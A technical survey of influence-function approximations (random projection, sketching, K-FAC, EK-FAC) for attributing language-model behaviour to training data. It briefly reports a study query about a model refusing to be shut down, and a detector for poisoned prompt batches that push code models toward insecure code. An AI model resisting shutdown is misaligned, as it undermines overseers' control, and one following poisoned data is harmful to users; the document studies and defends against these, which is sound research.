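A random projection that preserves dot products doesn't necessarily preserve products with the inverse curvature matrix. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) proves that, without damping, the projected scores are exact only if the projection dimension $k$ is at least the rank of the curvature matrix. On QNLI, with 50,000 training examples, that rank could be as high as 50,000, while TRAK used 4,000 dimensions. With damping, the required $k$ depends on the matrix's effective dimension instead, so a small random projection is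 also accurate when the spectrum makes truncation safe.

Projecting to too few dimensions can also hide influential examples. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), projecting from $d$ parameters to $k$ dimensions shrinks an example's self-influence by a factor of about $k/d$, but shrinks the bound on its influence on an unrelated example only by about $\sqrt{k/d}$. If $k$ is too small, the two influences become hard to tell apart. Under the assumptions of the proof, a reliable ranking needs $k$ to be much larger than $d/\lVert\beta^*\rVert^2$, where $\beta^*$ is the true parameter vector.

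### Sketching and the Hessians of language models

A random projection matrix can itself be too large to store. Park and colleagues note that the matrix would take more than a terabyte for 300 million parameters and 1,024 dimensions, so their software generates the entries as needed. Projection time then grows with the number of dimensions. In *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape*, Schioppa (2024) measured 0.36 seconds for 4,096 dimensions and 15.5 seconds for 262,144 in a test on one GPU.

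Schioppa replaced the dense matrix with a sequence of fast operations. One version, AFFD, flips the signs of random entries, mixes all the entries with a fast transform, multiplies each by a random number, mixes them again and keeps the first $k$. It took about 0.2 seconds at either size. On GPT-2, dot products of the compressed gradients reached a correlation of 0.95 with those of the full gradients at 1,024 dimensions, and 0.99 at 8,192. The full gradient of a single layer gave correlations between 0.16 and 0.90, so using only one layer distorted the scores more than compressing the gradients of all layers.

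The same technique reduces the memory that Arnoldi iteration needs. Building a 1,000-dimensional Krylov subspace for GPT-2 Large, which has 770 million parameters, would take about 3 terabytes. An earlier study of smaller networks had stopped at about 90 dimensions. Schioppa runs the iteration on short vectors. Each step expands a vector to full length, multiplies it by the Hessian and projects the result back down. With about a million entries per vector, 1,000 vectors take 4 gigabytes. In a separate test, sketches of 1,024 dimensions estimated the ten largest eigenvalues with an average error below 5%.

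Schioppa used this method to track the Hessians of three language models during fine-tuning. Research on smaller networks had suggested that negative eigenvalues shrink in magnitude as training proceeds. They did shrink relative to the positive eigenvalues in GPT-2 Large and BART, but they stayed relatively large in RoBERTa. The earlier research had also found one fewer outlying eigenvalue than there are classes, which would mean two for the three-class task, but RoBERTa had six.

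Schioppa and colleagues justified keeping the leading eigenvectors partly by citing evidence that gradient updates align with them. In the language models, the gradient's alignment with the outlying eigenvectors was 35% for GPT-2 Large, 27% for RoBERTa and 8% for BART, lower than in the smaller networks. The alignment argument is therefore weaker for language models than for the networks the evidence came from, although Arnoldi can keep more eigenvectors than these few outliers.

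## K-FAC: two small matrices for each layer

Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (K-FAC) uses two small matrices for each layer to estimate the curvature in every direction, whereas a low-rank approximation keeps a few directions of the curvature matrix and drops or simplifies the rest. One of the two matrices comes from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced the method to train networks in fewer steps. K-FAC's accuracy depends on two assumptions about the network, and either can fail while the other holds.

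### The gradient of a linear layer

A linear layer takes a vector $a$ of $M$ input activations and multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$ to get $P$ outputs, $s=Wa$. (Appending a constant 1 to $a$ takes care of any bias.) Let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $s$. The weight $W_{jk}$ affects the loss only through the output $s_j$, which it changes at rate $a_k$, so its derivative is $\delta_ja_k$. The full weight gradient is the outer product

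$$\nabla_W L=\delta a^\top.$$

With 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the layer has 67 million weights, but about 20,000 numbers determine all their derivatives.

The Kronecker product $A\otimes S$ replaces each entry of $A$ with that entry times the whole matrix $S$:

$$A\otimes S=\begin{pmatrix}A_{11}S&\cdots&A_{1M}S\\ \vdots&\ddots&\vdots\\ A_{M1}S&\cdots&A_{MM}S\end{pmatrix}.$$

Stacking the columns of $\delta a^\top$ into one long vector gives $a\otimes\delta$. If the labels come from the model's own predictions, as the Fisher matrix requires, the layer's Gauss-Newton block is

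$$G_\ell=\mathbb{E}\big[(a\otimes\delta)(a\otimes\delta)^\top\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\otimes\delta\delta^\top\big].$$

This is still exact. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, point out that the curvature of a linear layer is a sum of Kronecker products. Such a sum has no simple inverse in general, so K-FAC replaces it with a single product:

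$$G_\ell\approx\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]\otimes\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]=A\otimes S.$$

### Ignoring curvature between layers

The curvature matrix of the whole network also has blocks that link different layers. The block for layers $i$ and $j$ is large when changing either layer moves the model's outputs in similar ways. K-FAC sets these blocks to zero, which makes the matrix block-diagonal, so each layer's block can be inverted separately.

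A network with two one-weight layers shows what this discards. Let the output be $u=w_1w_2$ with both weights equal to 1, and use squared error. The Gauss-Newton matrix and its block-diagonal version are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising one weight slightly while lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output almost unchanged, so the true curvature in that direction is zero. The block-diagonal version has curvature 1 in every direction. With damping of 0.1 and both gradients equal to $(1,1)$, the score's magnitude is $2/2.1\approx0.95$ with the full matrix and $2/1.1\approx1.82$ with the block-diagonal one. In a chain of ten such layers, the two values are 0.99 and 9.09. In a real network the error differs between directions, so it can change the ranking of examples, which a constant factor would not.

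Martens and Grosse defend the premise by arguing that the inverse of the Fisher matrix can be close to block-diagonal even when the matrix itself is not. The Fisher matrix is the covariance matrix of gradients with sampled labels. In the inverse of a covariance matrix, the entry for two variables is small if one adds little to a linear prediction of the other once all the remaining variables are known. The best predictors of one weight's derivative are probably the derivatives of other weights in the same layer, followed by those in adjacent layers. The argument fails in the two-weight example because each layer has only one weight, so the only useful predictor is in the other layer.

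Martens and Grosse checked this on a small digit classifier with 20 units per hidden layer. The block-diagonal version was a poor approximation to the Kronecker-factored matrix for the whole network, but its inverse was reasonably close to that matrix's inverse. A more complicated version that also keeps the links between adjacent layers was significantly closer.

Hong and colleagues review other support for the premise. In linear models and networks with one hidden layer, the off-diagonal blocks provably become negligible relative to the diagonal ones as the number of output classes grows. This is encouraging for language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens, but the proof applies only at random initialization. According to an older analysis, cross-entropy weakens the links between hidden units as predictions become confident, but squared error may not. That analysis also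 covers only one hidden layer, and in Hong and colleagues' own small networks, the links between layers grew much stronger with depth.

The premise also has a practical benefit. With no links between layers, the influence score is a sum of one term per layer:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m)\approx-\sum_\ell g_{q,\ell}^\top(\widehat G_\ell+\lambda I)^{-1}g_{m,\ell}.$$

Grosse and colleagues use this sum to see which parts of a language model carry an example's influence. *Steering by Influence* uses the separate terms to vary each example's weight by layer when it adjusts a model's activations. The sum has just one term per layer because of the approximation, and the full inverse would add terms for pairs of layers.

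### Treating activations and output gradients as independent

K-FAC treats activations and output gradients as independent, which lets it replace the average of products with a product of averages. The replacement is exact if the products of activations, $a_ka_l$, are uncorrelated with the products of output gradients, $\delta_i\delta_j$. Martens and Grosse call it a "major approximation" that probably won't become exact under any realistic assumptions.

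A layer with a single weight and two equally likely cases is enough to test K-FAC's approximation. The true curvature is the average of $a^2\delta^2$, while K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$ by the average of $\delta^2$. Both depend only on squares, so the signs of the gradients make no difference.

| Two equally likely cases $(a,\delta)$ | True curvature | K-FAC | True inverse, damping 0.1 | K-FAC inverse, damping 0.1 |
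|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,2)$ or $(0,0)$ | 8 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| $(2,0)$ or $(0,2)$ | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0.24 |

The averages of $a^2$ and $\delta^2$ are both 2 in each row, so K-FAC gives the same estimate for every row. When large activations and large gradients occur together, it gives the direction about twice the weight it should have in the inverse. When they never occur together, the parameter's gradient is always zero and the direction is flat, but K-FAC gives it only 1/41 of the weight it should have. As with low-rank truncation, the larger error is in the flat direction.

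Hong and colleagues mention that in real networks, some inputs can cause high activations and large error signals together, and some parameters can be rarely active and also rarely receive large gradients. K-FAC averages away this information about individual examples.

Martens and Grosse derive an exact expression for the error in terms of higher-order cumulants, which measure interactions among three or four variables that pairwise correlations can't explain. These cumulants are zero when the activations and gradients are jointly Gaussian, so the error is small if their distribution is close to Gaussian. The derivation requires labels sampled from the model, which is another reason not to use the training labels. Martens and Grosse know of no argument for why a network's activations and gradients should be nearly Gaussian. In their digit classifier, the total error over the middle four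 layers was 2,894, and the upper bound from the cumulants was 4,135. The bound was fairly close to the error, but these totals don't show how large the error was relative to the matrix.

The premise holds exactly for a deep linear network trained with squared error. Such a network has several weight matrices but no activation functions, so the derivative of its output with respect to any layer's output is a product of the later weight matrices, which is the same for every input. The average of $\delta\delta^\top$ over sampled labels is then also the same for every input, so it factors out of the average over inputs. Activation functions break the premise because the input determines which later units respond. Cross-entropy breaks it even in a linear network because the curvature of the loss depends on the predicted probabilities.

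### Inverting the two factors

Multiplying two Kronecker products multiplies their factors separately, so

$$(A\otimes S)(A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1})=AA^{-1}\otimes SS^{-1}=I,$$

and the inverse of $A\otimes S$ is $A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$. Software never needs to build this large matrix. It can arrange the layer's part of the query gradient as a $P\times M$ matrix $V$, the same shape as the weights, and compute the IHVP as

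$$S^{-1}VA^{-1}.$$

The table compares this with the full block, leaving out constant factors in the operation counts:

| | Full block | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers to store | $(MP)^2$ | $M^2+P^2$ |
| Operations to invert | $(MP)^3$ | $M^3+P^3$ |
| Operations per IHVP after inversion | $(MP)^2$ | $M^2P+MP^2$ |
| Memory for $M=4{,}096$, $P=16{,}384$ | 18 petabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |

Inverting the full block for this layer would take about $3\times10^{23}$ operations, compared with $4.5\times10^{12}$ for the two factors. K-FAC still uses a lot of memory, because the factors together have about four times as many entries as the layer has weights, and most of those entries are in the output factor $S$.

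The formula also shows what a K-FAC score measures. Suppose the query and the training example each use the layer once, with activations $a_q$ and $a_m$ and output gradients $\delta_q$ and $\delta_m$. The layer's term in the score is then

$$-\big(\delta_q^\top S^{-1}\delta_m\big)\big(a_q^\top A^{-1}a_m\big).$$

It is large only if both the activations and the output gradients match after the inverses have reduced the weight of common patterns in each. The gradient $\delta_m$ comes from the real training label, and sampled labels are used only to estimate $S$.

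The order of the factors is a common source of bugs. Dangel and colleagues explain that $A\otimes S$ applies when software stacks the columns of the weight matrix, and $S\otimes A$ when it stacks the rows. Both products have the same size, so using the wrong one may not cause an error message.

### Damping the factors separately

Adding $\lambda I$ to $A\otimes S$ gives a sum of two Kronecker products, so the simple rule for the inverse no longer applies. Martens and Grosse get around this by adding a constant to each factor:

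$$\big(A+\pi\sqrt\lambda\,I\big)\otimes\Big(S+\frac{\sqrt\lambda}{\pi}\,I\Big).$$

The positive number $\pi$ divides the damping between the factors. (It has nothing to do with the circle constant or with predicted probabilities.) Multiplying out gives the intended $A\otimes S+\lambda I$ plus an error of

$$\pi\sqrt\lambda\,(I\otimes S)+\frac{\sqrt\lambda}{\pi}\,(A\otimes I).$$

They choose $\pi$ to keep a bound on this error small. In their experience, one of the best choices is the square root of the ratio of $A$'s average eigenvalue to $S$'s.

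The error never has negative eigenvalues, so separate damping is always at least as strong as intended. It can be much stronger in directions that combine a large eigenvalue of one factor with a small eigenvalue of the other. Suppose each factor has eigenvalues 10 and 0.01, so that $\pi=1$, and let $\lambda=0.01$:

| Eigenvalues of $A$ and $S$ | Undamped product | Intended damping | Separate damping |
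|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 100 | 100.01 | 102.01 |
| 10 and 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.0121 |

In the middle row, the damped eigenvalue is ten times too large, so the direction gets a tenth of its proper weight in the inverse.

This error is avoidable because the eigenvalues of $A\otimes S$ are the products of the eigenvalues of $A$ and $S$. Software can compute the eigenvectors of both factors, express the gradient in terms of them, and divide each component by the corresponding eigenvalue of $A\otimes S$ plus $\lambda$. This still requires only calculations on the small matrices. Martens and Grosse found that separate damping often worked better than exact damping for training and called the reasons "somewhat mysterious". That is weak support for using it in attribution, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the PBRF penalizes changes to the parameters,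 and separate damping alters that penalty by a different amount in each direction.

### Weights shared across tokens

The outer-product formula describes a layer that acts once per example. A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, so with $T$ positions the weight gradient is a sum:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t\otimes\delta_t.$$

The layer's curvature now includes products between different positions. In the two extremes that Grosse and colleagues describe, the curvature is $T$ times that of a single position if the terms for different positions are independent, and $T^2$ times if they are identical. The right factor probably differs between directions. Grosse and colleagues suggest that directions related to grammatical roles may be mostly independent across tokens, while those related to the topic of a text may be correlated over long distances. With 512 tokens, the two extremes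 differ by a factor of 512, so no single rescaling can fit both.

This doesn't conflict with the earlier result that gradients of different tokens' losses are uncorrelated when the labels are sampled. That result is about separate terms of the loss, while the positions here are places where the layer acts. Through attention, one token's loss can depend on the layer's output at many earlier positions.

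Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures*, distinguish two ways to handle shared weights. K-FAC-expand treats each position as a separate example and drops the products between positions:

$$A=\frac1{NT}\sum_{n,t}a_{n,t}a_{n,t}^\top,\qquad S=\frac1N\sum_{n,t}\delta_{n,t}\delta_{n,t}^\top.$$

K-FAC-reduce combines the positions within each example first. It averages the activations and adds up the output gradients:

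$$\bar a_n=\frac1T\sum_t a_{n,t},\quad \hat\delta_n=\sum_t\delta_{n,t},\qquad A=\frac1N\sum_n\bar a_n\bar a_n^\top,\quad S=\frac1N\sum_n\hat\delta_n\hat\delta_n^\top.$$

With one weight, one example and two positions, the results are:

| Activations | Output gradients | True curvature | Expand | Reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | $(1,1)$ | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| $(1,1)$ | $(1,-1)$ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $(1,-1)$ | $(1,-1)$ | 4 | 2 | 0 |

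Reduce is correct if either the activations or the gradients are the same at both positions, but it misses the curvature entirely when activations and gradients vary together. Expand always gives 2, which is the correct average if the first two rows are equally likely, meaning that the gradients at the two positions are unrelated.

Expand suits models with a separate loss for each position, such as language models, and reduce suits models that combine the positions before making one prediction, as many image classifiers do. Eschenhagen and colleagues prove that each version is exact in its own setting for deep linear networks with squared error. For reduce, the proof also requires the network to combine positions by a scaled sum, such as an average. The proof for expand requires each output to depend on only one position. Attention breaks this condition even in very simple transformers, so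 neither version is guaranteed to be exact for language models.

Reduce needs less computation than expand. On nanoGPT, a small implementation of GPT-2, it took 70% of the time. The two versions performed about equally well as optimizers for a vision transformer and a graph network. Eschenhagen and colleagues also used the curvature to choose the strength of weight decay for an image classifier. Reduce took half as long there, but the resulting model had a higher test loss. Without data augmentation, the loss was 0.70 with reduce and 0.42 with expand. With augmentation, it was 0.35 with reduce and 0.24 with expand. Similar performance as optimizers is therefore not good evidence that the two versions would give similar influence scores.

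Transformer implementations have generally used K-FAC-expand. Grosse and colleagues also fit $A$ and $S$ as if tokens were independent, but then apply EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction, using gradients summed over the whole sequence.

### One fit for all queries

The full procedure for influence scores is short:

1. Run training inputs through the model and record the activations entering each layer.
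2. Sample labels from the model's predictions, backpropagate, and record the gradients at each layer's outputs.
3. Average $aa^\top$ and $\delta\delta^\top$ to get the two factors for each layer.
4. Damp and invert the factors.
5. For each query, compute $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$ in every layer and take dot products with the training gradients.

Only the last step depends on the query. In optimization, the weights change at every step, so the factors soon become outdated. To save time, Martens and Grosse kept running averages of the factors and recomputed the inverses only once every 20 steps. They also rescaled each update using a product with the exact Fisher matrix. Without this rescaling, the updates did not improve the objective unless the damping was very strong. K-FAC's success in training therefore depended partly on rescaling, which the procedure above doesn't include, although rescaling an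 entire IHVP would not change the ranking of training examples.

In attribution, the model's weights are already fixed, so the factors are inverted once and every query shares the result. Grosse and colleagues point out that the computation needed for this inversion is therefore inconsequential, although it is substantial in optimization. LiSSA has to start again for each query. *Concept Influence* (2026) fits Kronecker factors on 5,000 training examples by default, saves them to disk and reuses them in later runs.

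Several studies from 2026 change the factors. *Under the Influence* (2026) fits them for every linear layer except the one that produces the logits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that layer's output factor alone would have 10 billion entries. The study also describes a whitened version, which multiplies both the query gradient and the training gradients by the square root of the approximate inverse Hessian, so the score becomes a plain dot product. This square root can be computed from the two factors separately, because the square root of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the square roots.

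In *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026) keep only one factor per weight matrix. They work on the multilayer perceptron layers of code models with 3 billion to 7 billion parameters, where one side of each matrix is the model's hidden size and the other is larger. They drop the factor for the larger side, in effect treating it as the identity. For the example layer above, this would reduce the memory for the factors from 1.1 gigabytes to 67 megabytes. They also scale each example's gradient to length 1 before averaging, and set the damping in proportion to the factor's average eigenvalue.

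*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) normalizes gradients in a similar way for image-generating diffusion models, so that examples with large gradients don't dominate the scores. With normalized gradients, the factors no longer estimate the Gauss-Newton Hessian, so the scores can no longer be interpreted as the derivative of the PBRF. This matters less to Quinzan and colleagues, who use influence only as a test statistic for detecting batches of prompts that lead a model to write insecure code. Their detector reached an AUROC (the chance that it ranks a contaminated batch above a clean one) of up to 0.98 when a moderate or large share of the prompts was malicious. The simplified scores can therefore separate the two kinds of batch, but this result doesn't show that they predict the effect of individual training examples.

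## EK-FAC and its use on language models

K-FAC's two factors determine both the eigenvectors and the eigenvalues of a layer's curvature matrix. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC) keeps the eigenvectors but measures the eigenvalues directly from gradients. George, Laurent and colleagues introduced it in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018) to train networks faster. Grosse and colleagues were the first to use it for influence functions, which let them study language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

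### Measuring the eigenvalues

Write the two K-FAC factors as $A=Q_A\Lambda_AQ_A^\top$ and $S=Q_S\Lambda_SQ_S^\top$, where the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ are eigenvectors and $\Lambda_A$ and $\Lambda_S$ are diagonal matrices of eigenvalues. Then

$$A\otimes S=(Q_A\otimes Q_S)(\Lambda_A\otimes\Lambda_S)(Q_A\otimes Q_S)^\top.$$

The curvature matrix of a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million eigenvalues, but K-FAC derives them all from the 20,480 eigenvalues of the two factors.

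There is a more direct way to find the curvature along a given direction. The Gauss-Newton block is an average of gradient products, so its curvature along a unit vector $q$ is the mean square of the gradient's component along $q$, with labels sampled from the model. EK-FAC measures this value for each of K-FAC's eigenvectors. The procedure takes two passes over a sample of training data:

1. In the first pass, fit each layer's $A$ and $S$ as in K-FAC.
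2. Compute the eigenvectors $Q_A$ and $Q_S$, and discard the eigenvalues.
3. In the second pass, sample labels again and arrange each example's gradient for the layer as a $P\times M$ matrix $D$. Compute $Q_S^\top DQ_A$, square every entry, and average over examples. The result is a $P\times M$ matrix $\Lambda$ of measured eigenvalues.
4. For each query, arrange the layer's query gradient as a matrix $V$ and compute the IHVP:

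$$Q_S\left[\frac{Q_S^\top VQ_A}{\Lambda+\lambda}\right]Q_A^\top.$$

EK-FAC adds the damping $\lambda$ to every entry of $\Lambda$, then divides by the result entry by entry. This damps the whole block by exactly the intended amount, avoiding the error from damping $A$ and $S$ separately. The number of operations per query is of the same order as in K-FAC.

Two details can cause errors in an implementation. First, the third step needs the gradient of each example. Gradients with sampled labels average to zero, so squaring a batch's average gradient would make the eigenvalues too small by a factor of the batch size. Second, Grosse and colleagues put the transposes on the opposite matrices in the expanded formula, which is correct only if the eigenvectors are the rows of $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ rather than the columns.

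K-FAC gave a curvature of 4 in both one-weight examples. With the correction, EK-FAC gives the true values, 8 and 0, because a single weight has only one direction and EK-FAC measures the curvature along it.

### What the correction guarantees

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. George and colleagues prove that EK-FAC's error in this norm is never larger than K-FAC's. Let $G_\ell$ be the layer's true block, $Q=Q_A\otimes Q_S$ the shared eigenvectors, and $D$ any diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. Rotating a matrix does not change its Frobenius norm, so

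$$\lVert G_\ell-QDQ^\top\rVert_F^2=\sum_i\big([Q^\top G_\ell Q]_{ii}-D_{ii}\big)^2+\sum_{i\ne j}[Q^\top G_\ell Q]_{ij}^2.$$

The eigenvalues appear only in the first sum. EK-FAC sets $D_{ii}$ to the mean squared gradient along eigenvector $i$, which is $[Q^\top G_\ell Q]_{ii}$, so the first sum is zero. K-FAC has the same second sum, and its first sum can't be negative.

The second sum measures how far K-FAC's eigenvectors are from the true ones, and EK-FAC does nothing to reduce it. A layer with two inputs, one output and two equally likely cases shows the effect. In one case the input is $(2,1)$ and the squared output gradient is 2. In the other, the input is $(2,-1)$ and the output gradient is 0. The true block and its approximations are

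$$G_\ell=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{K-FAC}=\text{EK-FAC}=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The input factor averages over both cases, so its off-diagonal entries cancel and its eigenvectors are the coordinate axes. The mean squared gradients along those axes are 4 and 1. K-FAC already had these values, so the correction changes nothing. The true block is flat along $(1,-2)$, but the approximation has no flat direction.

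With damping 1, a query gradient of $(0,1)$ and a training gradient of $(2,1)$, the two calculations give

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}=\frac16,\qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}=\frac12.$$

The influence score is the negative of these values, so EK-FAC makes its magnitude three times too large. For a training gradient of $(3,1)$, the exact calculation gives $-\frac16$ but EK-FAC still gives $\frac12$, so its score has the wrong sign.

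EK-FAC never gives one of its own eigenvectors more weight than the exact damped inverse does. In a matrix with only positive eigenvalues, each diagonal entry of the inverse is at least the reciprocal of the corresponding entry of the matrix, and EK-FAC uses that reciprocal as the weight. In the example, the second axis gets a weight of $\frac12$ instead of $\frac56$.

K-FAC can therefore come closer than EK-FAC to the right weight by accident. Suppose one example has input $(3,2)$ and a squared output gradient of 2, and another has input $(6,-1)$ and a squared output gradient of 0. With damping 1, the second axis should have a weight of 0.71. K-FAC gives it 0.29 and EK-FAC gives it 0.20, even though EK-FAC's matrix is closer to the true one in Frobenius norm. George and colleagues acknowledge that a better approximation of the matrix does not guarantee a better product with the inverse.

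How much this matters depends on how correlated the gradient's components are along K-FAC's eigenvectors. George and colleagues measured these correlations for 250 parameters in one layer of a small MNIST network and found them far weaker than those between the gradient's components in the original parameter coordinates. This supports the method, but only for a small part of a small model.

The training experiments in the EK-FAC paper are less relevant to attribution. With the eigenvectors computed once and kept fixed during training, K-FAC's eigenvalues quickly drifted away from the true ones, while EK-FAC's stayed much closer because EK-FAC kept re-estimating them. In attribution the weights don't change, so EK-FAC's only remaining advantage is that its eigenvalues are more accurate even without drift.

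When choosing directions for their compressed gradient store, Heo and colleagues correct for the off-diagonal terms that EK-FAC omits. They start with a large set of EK-FAC's eigenvectors, then use the full second moment of the training gradients within that set to find the final directions.

### Adapting EK-FAC to transformers

Grosse and colleagues computed influence only through the weights of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which process each token separately. They held the attention weights, embeddings and normalization parameters fixed. The MLP blocks contain most of a transformer's parameters, and earlier research had located factual knowledge there. Grosse and colleagues still expected to miss some influence that passes through the other weights.

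To handle weights shared across tokens, Grosse and colleagues fit $A$ and $S$ as if the positions were independent. In the second pass, they sum the gradient over all positions before squaring its components. The squared sum is larger for directions where the tokens' gradients tend to have the same sign than for directions where they tend to cancel, so each direction gets its own adjustment for correlations between tokens.

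Squaring the summed gradient gives the right curvature in all three earlier two-position cases, where K-FAC-expand always gave 2. But in a real layer, the eigenvectors still come from factors that ignore correlations between tokens. Grosse and colleagues point out that EK-FAC can therefore miss large off-diagonal terms if those correlations don't align with the eigenvectors.

They set the damping separately for each layer, at a tenth of the layer's mean eigenvalue:

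$$\lambda_\ell=0.1\times\text{mean}(\Lambda_\ell).$$

Rotating a gradient doesn't change its length, so a layer's mean eigenvalue $m$ equals its mean squared gradient per parameter and doesn't depend on the eigenvectors. A direction with no curvature gets a weight of $1/(0.1m)$ and a direction with average curvature gets $1/(1.1m)$, so no direction can have more than 11 times the weight of one with average curvature.

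Under this rule, if all of one layer's gradients were ten times larger, its eigenvalues and damping would be 100 times larger, and its contribution to the score would stay the same. With a single damping value for the whole network, layers with small gradients would contribute less. The layerwise rule corresponds to a PBRF that penalizes parameter changes more strongly in layers with large gradients.

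### Validation on small networks and an 810-million-parameter model

Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC, LiSSA and a plain gradient dot product with the PBRF. Their small models were perceptrons with two hidden layers, trained on two regression datasets and on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 10 random test examples, they scored 500 random training examples with all three methods and measured how well each method's scores correlated with the PBRF. They computed the PBRF by training on its objective until convergence, and ran LiSSA for as many steps as there were training examples.

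On every task, EK-FAC and LiSSA both matched the PBRF better than the dot product did, which shows that curvature information improved the scores. EK-FAC's correlations were comparable to LiSSA's, and EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries, even including the time to fit it. LiSSA uses the Gauss-Newton Hessian without K-FAC's assumptions, so the similar correlations suggest that those assumptions did little harm on these tasks.

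They repeated the comparison on a language model with 810 million parameters, using five queries, and found the same ranking of methods. This test is less exact because the PBRF is hard to optimize for a large model, so they approximated it with many steps of the Adam optimizer. Any error in that optimization lowers the measured correlation of all three methods.

The methods also retrieved different examples from 100,000 training sequences. For a query about a model's refusal to be shut down, EK-FAC's top result was a talk about Spartan warriors that shared the phrase "as long as possible" with the query, while the dot product's was instructions for a paper craft project. For a query about how economists measure inflation, EK-FAC's top result was an article on Social Security and the Consumer Price Index, while the dot product's was a glossary of titles for damaged cars.

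*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* measures the trade-off between accuracy and time on a small GPT-NeoX model with about 1.6 million MLP and attention parameters. The reference is a long conjugate gradient run instead of the PBRF, so the comparison tests the inverse approximation and not the influence formula. Each of ten queries had 500 candidate training examples:

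| Method | Rank correlation with reference | Preparation | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.219 | None | 5.8 seconds |
| LiSSA | 0.518 | None | 1.25 hours |
| EK-FAC, MLP weights only | 0.523 | 1.14 hours | 2.6 seconds |
| EK-FAC, MLP and attention weights | 0.612 | 1.17 hours | 3.6 seconds |
| Conjugate gradients | Reference | None | 15 minutes |

Including preparation, EK-FAC takes less total time than LiSSA for any number of queries, and less than conjugate gradients for five or more. The dot product should be faster than EK-FAC, because EK-FAC does the same work plus an inverse-Hessian-vector product (IHVP). It was not faster in these measurements, so the times partly reflect differences in implementation.

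A correlation of 0.612 still means that many examples rank differently. Some of the disagreement may come from the reference. Conjugate gradients and LiSSA should reach the same answer for the same damped matrix, so their correlation of only 0.518 means that at least one had not converged.

The table also shows the effect of leaving out attention weights, which made up 25% of the parameters in this experiment but contributed 14.5% of the total influence. Leaving them out lowered the correlation from 0.612 to 0.523. The paper justifies using only MLP weights in large models on the grounds that this drop is small enough, but it is about a quarter of EK-FAC's advantage over the dot product.

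### A check against explicit curvature matrices

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, tested several curvature approximations before choosing EK-FAC for vision-language models with about 2 billion parameters. They computed influence through roughly 600 million of those parameters. Conjugate gradients with the raw Hessian repeatedly encountered negative curvature, and the ten most influential examples after 10 steps did not overlap with the ten after 160. Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix removed the negative curvature, but the solver did not converge reliably even with substantial damping.

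An empirical Fisher matrix built from 32 examples failed less obviously. The linear solve was accurate, and rankings from separate sets of 32 examples had a correlation of 0.993. But the rankings were stable because they were close to those of a plain dot product. The inverse barely changed the direction of the query gradient (the IHVP had a cosine similarity of 0.987 with it), because the 32 gradients covered so few of the 600 million dimensions that damping determined nearly all of the inverse.

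Yao and colleagues then tested EK-FAC in small settings where they could build the target curvature matrix explicitly. When they fitted EK-FAC to gradients of whole examples, it reached a cosine fidelity of 0.997 to 0.9996 across three kinds of input, which they call dense, ragged and masked.

These figures are encouraging, but Yao and colleagues' empirical Fisher result shows why a high cosine similarity should be compared with a baseline. If damping dominates, even an unmodified gradient can have a cosine similarity close to 1 with the exact IHVP. Cosine similarity also ignores errors in magnitude. Yao and colleagues did not check their influence scores against retraining, and they list this stronger validation as future work.

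### From 810 million to 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues did not repeat the comparisons with the PBRF and LiSSA on their models with 6.4, 22 and 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC's accuracy at 52 billion parameters is therefore extrapolated from results on a model about 64 times smaller.

To save memory on their largest model, which has 52 billion parameters, Grosse and colleagues split $A$ and $S$ into two blocks each. This treats half of a layer's inputs as uncorrelated with the other half, and does the same for its outputs. The split slightly lowered the correlation with scores from full EK-FAC on the 810-million-parameter model, but Grosse and colleagues did not test its effect on the larger one.

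The evidence at 52 billion parameters is mostly the text the method retrieved. Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million training sequences for most of their experiments, which they made feasible by reusing each training gradient across many queries. For the shutdown query, the top 20 sequences for the 810-million-parameter model shared short strings of words with the query but had little to do with its meaning. The top sequence for the largest model was a passage from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay.

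Crowdworkers judged most of the top sequences for seven queries to be relevant. This suggests that the scores contain real information, because a poor approximation would be more likely to return unrelated text, as the dot product did on the smaller model. But relevance is only an indirect test, because a text can be on topic without having much effect on the model.

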